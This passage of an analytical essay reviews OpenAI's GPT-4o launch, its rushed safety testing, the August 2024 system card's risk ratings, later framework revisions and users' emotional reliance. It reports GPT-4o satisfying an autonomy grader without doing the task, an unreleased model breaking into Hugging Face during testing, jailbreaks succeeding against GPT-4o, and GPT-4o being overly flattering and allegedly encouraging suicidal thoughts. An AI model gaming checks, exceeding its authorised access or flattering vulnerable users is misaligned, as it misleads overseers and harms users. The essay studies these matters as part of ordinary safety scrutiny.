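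The reader has the better argument about casting. Sky's actress said the backlash felt personal because Sky was her natural voice, and a ban on hiring people who naturally sound like a famous performer would let that performer shut them out of work. Altman's post is harder to defend, because it used Johansson's best-known role as an AI to promote the product. Johansson apparently never sued, so no court decided whether the post was enough to make OpenAI liable. OpenAI did not bring Sky back.

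### Leike's resignation

The dispute revived questions about Altman's candor. Axios' *Scarlett Johansson scandal puts OpenAI's Sam Altman back in the hot seat* (2024) noted that the directors who dismissed him in November 2023 had said he was "not consistently candid" with them. People were already asking whether they could trust OpenAI on safety, because Jan Leike had resigned that same week. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Both left just after the GPT-4o launch.

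On 17 May Leike explained why, saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and monitoring. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, but TechCrunch reported that the company often refused requests for a fraction of that. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

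In *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), Mowshowitz presumed that GPT-4o was one of the "shiny products" Leike had mentioned. Leike named no products and was mainly worried about later models, so his statement doesn't contradict Mowshowitz's calm verdict on GPT-4o. Leike's concern bears on whether OpenAI would be ready when it built something dangerous. Mowshowitz counted seven safety researchers who had left within six months, and did not think personal reasons could explain the pattern.

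He was also alarmed by the journalist Kelsey Piper's findings about OpenAI's exit agreements. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret, or lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the threat and was embarrassed by it, but Mowshowitz did not believe him. He pointed out that outsiders could no longer take former employees' silence as a sign that they had nothing to report.

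Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint statement that cited the Preparedness Framework as one of the company's safeguards. They wrote that they did not yet know when more capable systems would meet OpenAI's safety bar for release, and that "it’s ok if that pushes out release timelines". Mowshowitz found nothing new in their reply.

That week, in *AI #65*, Mowshowitz also discussed a small test by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Palisade tried a few common jailbreaks on 50 harmful requests and found that they worked well on GPT-4o but had limited success against other leading models. Mowshowitz thought users could do little serious harm with a model of this kind, but he cared about what the result implied about the people in charge of safety. Their first job, he wrote, was to stop current models from doing things that OpenAI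 had decided they must not do. He could have accepted a deliberate loosening of safeguards for this model if OpenAI had announced one, but he had heard no such announcement.

### A week of testing

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week to meet the May launch date, and that some of the safety staff had felt pressed to hurry. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the paper that the week had been long enough to complete the tests, though the schedule was tight.

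Mowshowitz contrasted this with GPT-4, which OpenAI had tested for months. He accepted that preparing the tests in advance should save some time, but did not believe anyone could adequately test a new frontier model in a week. He thought a week was enough only for superficial and automated checks.

Mowshowitz still said that GPT-4o had never worried him, because it was not substantially smarter than GPT-4. But he added that a company learns whether a model is smarter or more dangerous by running the tests, so it can't justify skipping them by saying the model is safe. This exposes a weakness in his launch review, where he accepted OpenAI's risk ratings because of the model's general ability. Even if his guess about GPT-4o was right, it was no substitute for testing, because if OpenAI rushed its tests whenever it expected a model to pass, the tests would be least useful when it was wrong.

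He was probably too absolute about the week. If OpenAI had already tested a nearly finished version and found it far below the danger thresholds, a short final round might have been enough. But OpenAI's own framework called for worst-case tests, and outsiders could not tell how much margin there was, because the company had said only that no category scored above Medium. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the scorecard or the evaluations, or said which categories were Low and which Medium. OpenAI did not publish the ratings until August.

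Later reporting suggests that the hurry was not unique to GPT-4o. In the spring of 2025 the Financial Times described OpenAI cutting corners on safety testing, and *Don't Worry About the Vase* listed the article among that week's three big stories about the company. The article was about OpenAI's testing in general, so the main evidence about GPT-4o's week of testing is still what the Post's sources said and the Preparedness team member's admission that time was short.

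## The August 2024 system card and its risk scores

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after it released the model. OpenAI had promised in its framework to publish a scorecard with a level for each category of risk. Before the card, it had said only that no category scored above Medium and, from late July, on its GPT-4o page, that the overall level was Medium. The card gave ratings for four categories and described the tests behind them. Mowshowitz was "very happy" to have it, and nothing in it made him think the release had been a mistake, but he objected to the delay.

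### A report three months late

Mowshowitz reviewed the card in *AI #77*, one of his weekly updates. He had thought system cards were supposed to be published with the model, and by August OpenAI had already released a newer version of GPT-4o. He wondered whether the company had been waiting for METR, an organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. METR and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models could deceive their overseers, tested GPT-4o only after the public could use it for text. Mowshowitz argued that if such tests are part of a company's safety process, it can't release the model before running them.

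OpenAI presented the outside work as an additional layer of validation and wrote that it had run its own tests throughout training, with "a final sweep before model launch". On that account, the decision to launch rested on internal tests, including those from the hurried week the Washington Post had described, and METR's and Apollo's findings could not have changed it. The policy researcher David Manheim, whom Mowshowitz quoted, asked whether OpenAI had finished testing before the launch and, if so, why it had held back the report. The mention of a final sweep answers only the first question. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had complained about the missing scorecard, welcomed the card but thought outside testing before release would have been much better.

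The delay mattered less for speech. More than 100 outside red teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o from early March to late June. The last group used the new voice mode on iPhones, before most of the public had it.

Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI had broken a promise it made to the White House in July 2023, when it voluntarily committed to publishing safety reports on significant new models. OpenAI described the card as consistent with this commitment, which to Mowshowitz sounded like an admission that the company had failed to keep it for three months. The commitment set no deadline, so OpenAI could say it had technically complied. But a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to rely on a model, and by August many were already relying on GPT-4o.

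METR turned GPT-4o into a simple agent, a program that works through tasks in many steps, and compared it with people given different amounts of time. In one version of the card, OpenAI counted 86 tasks and reported that METR had found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4. In the version on its website, OpenAI counted 77 tasks and omitted that finding. Apollo found that GPT-4o reasoned well about other people's beliefs when answering questions, but poorly when it had to use that reasoning to complete a task. Apollo thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, which means gaming its oversight in pursuit of a goal. Mowshowitz found nothing surprising in either assessment.

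OpenAI has since given METR and Apollo closer access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which they and two other organisations work on site to evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models.

### Safeguards for speech

Much of the card concerns GPT-4o's voice. The model can imitate voices it hears, and in testing it occasionally did so by accident. In one recording it shouts "No!" and carries on in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI trained it to use only a few approved voices. It also added a classifier that compares the output with the approved voice and ends the conversation if they differ. In OpenAI's tests the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4 per cent of its alarms in English were false. After the Sky dispute, Mowshowitz thought the reasons for a fixed set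 of voices "should be obvious by now".

Mowshowitz was more critical of the other restrictions. OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices, which raised the rate of correct refusals from 83 to 98 per cent. He didn't share the concern, since nobody seems upset when a person recognises a voice. He called OpenAI's case for blocking erotic and violent speech "extremely lame" and wanted a setting that let users decide.

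OpenAI also trained the model not to guess a speaker's intelligence or race from the sound of a voice, though it could make a hedged guess about an accent. Mowshowitz found such rules odd because the model still detects and responds to the evidence, and is only trained not to be too explicit about it. That would matter if GPT-4o gave some speakers worse answers. OpenAI tested for this with 27 English voices from many countries and found no significant loss of ability compared with its own system voices, and no difference in what the model refused.

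Mowshowitz didn't discuss a limitation of these tests. OpenAI made most of the spoken questions by running written ones through a speech generator, and it acknowledged that this left out background noise, people talking over each other and variations in tone. It also had anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions, which are common when people talk to a phone, weakened the model's safeguards.

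### The four ratings

OpenAI based the framework ratings mainly on GPT-4o's text abilities and tested speech only for persuasion.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for cybersecurity after testing it on 172 tasks from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text. GPT-4o had standard hacking tools and ten attempts at each task. It solved 19 per cent of the high-school tasks, none of the collegiate ones and 1 per cent of the professional ones. It often started sensibly, then stuck to a failing plan or missed the key insight. Mowshowitz was confident that GPT-4o was safe here, but he worried that testing a model only on its own might miss important abilities in later ones. The problem already applied to GPT-4o, because under the framework a model reaches Medium if it makes skilled attackers more than twice as fast, and a test with no human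 attackers doesn't measure that.

OpenAI also rated biological threats Low. It randomly assigned experts and novices to answer relevant questions with help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a research version trained not to refuse. Mowshowitz read the chart as evidence that the model was highly useful and that its safeguards did little to limit that usefulness. Novices sometimes outscored experts, which made him suspect the groups were too small. He didn't think the extra capability made the release wrong, but he wrote that "this is not a negative result". Stein-Perlman also thought GPT-4o had clearly helped. Answering questions is far easier than producing a weapon, so higher scores don't necessarily mean much more danger. But OpenAI didn't say how large an improvement would have counted as Medium, so readers can't check the rating.

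Persuasion was the only category rated above Low. In the text experiment, OpenAI compared GPT-4o articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on political topics such as abortion and the minimum wage. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human writers in 3 of 12 cases. Under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance, that result put text persuasion marginally into Medium.

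OpenAI tested spoken persuasion on more than 3,800 people in US states with safe Senate races. Participants either listened to a political audio clip or held a conversation, with GPT-4o or a person as the speaker. OpenAI then measured how much their preferences between hypothetical parties changed.

| Speaker and format | Effect at once | Effect a week later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, audio clip | 6.08% | −0.72% |
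| Person, audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |
| GPT-4o, conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Person, conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% |

GPT-4o's audio clips had 78 per cent of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of human conversations, so OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of speech Low. Mowshowitz concluded that text was more dangerous than voice and that both were less persuasive than humans. The experiments don't establish that text is more dangerous, because OpenAI tested the two differently. It compared text with professional articles on policy questions, and speech with human speakers on party preference.

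GPT-4o scored Low on model autonomy. It failed all 100 trials of tasks a model would need to complete to copy itself and keep running. It managed single steps, such as logging into a remote machine, but lost time to simple mistakes. In a few trials it satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task. In one of these, it set up a web server that looked right but never ran the model it was supposed to serve.

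Mowshowitz remarked only that OpenAI hadn't found anything, although GPT-4o did reasonably well on coding interview questions. It solved 63 per cent of OpenAI's own interview problems on the first try. This makes the Low rating less certain than the replication result suggests, because a model can also reach Medium by completing well-specified coding tasks in a small repository. In December 2023, Mowshowitz had predicted that GPT-4 would probably meet this coding condition before it could acquire resources on its own. OpenAI justified the rating by saying that GPT-4o could not "robustly take autonomous actions", which is closer to the condition on acquiring resources.

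### Two ways to reach Medium

Mowshowitz had published his own ratings of GPT-4 Turbo eight months earlier, on his decimal scale, where Medium starts at 2.0.

| Category | Mowshowitz on GPT-4 Turbo, December 2023 | OpenAI on GPT-4o, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2.1 | Low |
| CBRN | 1.7, with a question mark | Low, for biological threats |
| Persuasion | 1.5 | Borderline Medium |
| Model autonomy | 1.8 | Low |

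He also gave 2.2 for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has yet identified. OpenAI gave GPT-4o no rating for these.

Mowshowitz and OpenAI both gave overall ratings of Medium, but among the four tracked categories, his rating came from cybersecurity and OpenAI's came from persuasion. He was estimating scores for an earlier model, so the two columns need not match. But GPT-4o was roughly as capable as GPT-4 Turbo, so a change in ability is unlikely to explain the lower cybersecurity score.

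A more likely explanation is that the thresholds don't specify how to measure what they describe. Mowshowitz presumed that GPT-4 saved attackers enough time to count as Medium, while OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o could win hacking contests on its own. Neither measured the time saved, but Mowshowitz was at least judging what the threshold describes. OpenAI has better evidence on persuasion, because it ran experiments and Mowshowitz had only an impression.

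The card's "borderline Medium" rating is about 2.0 on Mowshowitz's scale, well short of the 2.9 he had worried about and that OpenAI's statement in May had left possible. In 2023 he had mostly accepted that a company could release a model that just reached Medium, so by his own standard these ratings supported the release.

### The 2025 revision and the rules in 2026

Under the second version of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI would not have rated GPT-4o on persuasion. The new version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would deal with persuasion through its terms of service, by restricting political campaigning and lobbying and by monitoring use. OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels and kept High and Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025),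 OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium on persuasion.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz wrote that he was "definitely not okay" with dropping persuasion, which he had counted among the first version's strengths. OpenAI argued that many of the problems needed a society-wide response, and that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz replied that society could not cope with a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. The only technical reason he could find for the exclusion was the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He thought persuasion might well be irremediable, because people who had been persuaded would not want to stop it.

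He was also sorry to lose Low and Medium, though he could see the case for removing them. Every new model was at least Low, any decent one was probably Medium by now, and everyone had agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models. But the lower levels had let people track a model's progress towards danger, and without them outsiders would have less warning that a model was getting close to High. He repeated his GPT-4 Turbo ratings as an example of such tracking.

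Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing High-risk models with adequate safeguards, where it had previously ruled out anything above Medium. Mowshowitz called this a large retreat from the commitments, but noted that the rule for High models was much the same in practice, because the first version already let OpenAI release such a model once safeguards had brought its rating down to Medium. He doubted that the safeguards would hold, and concluded that OpenAI planned to rely on them even for models that crossed the Critical threshold.

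In 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first at that level, and set out stronger safeguards for release. One condition for Critical had also become easier to meet, as Mowshowitz had wanted, because it now refers to "many" hardened critical systems instead of all software projects.

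In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In that breach, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still used the three categories of 2025, which did not include persuasion, and the levels High and Critical.

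### Emotional reliance

OpenAI also discussed a danger it did not rate, that users might become emotionally attached to GPT-4o. During early testing, some users spoke to the model as if they had bonded with it, and one said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to study the longer-term effects. It suggested that talking to an AI might help lonely people, but might also reduce their need for human company and affect healthy relationships. It added that a model that remembered details about its users and did tasks for them could make people more dependent. Mowshowitz was "not too concerned", though he agreed that the subject seemed worth studying.

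Users' attachment to GPT-4o was easy to see a year later, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend or companion, and OpenAI restored access for paying customers within days. In October the company estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That is about 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users, though the estimate covers all of ChatGPT, not only GPT-4o.

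The most serious claims come from lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family, and that OpenAI designed it to foster dependence and rushed its safety testing. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed in November, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and delusions. These are the plaintiffs' accounts, not findings. OpenAI did acknowledge that its April 2025 update had made GPT-4o too flattering, but this doesn't establish what caused any death.

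OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

Mowshowitz described this danger better in his 2023 review of the first framework than in his comment on the card. In the review, he warned that "compounded use over time" might open up new vulnerabilities, and he listed seduction among the ordinary ways of getting what one wants from people. OpenAI's speech experiment exposed people to a single clip or conversation and checked their opinions a week later, so it could not have detected a bond that grew over months. Mowshowitz didn't point this out in August 2024, though he had the results.

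Mowshowitz later argued against dropping persuasion as a risk category, because people under a model's influence may not want that influence to stop. This argument fits the campaign to bring GPT-4o back better than his remark about emotional reliance does. It doesn't explain the whole campaign, since people also protest when a company withdraws a product they simply like.
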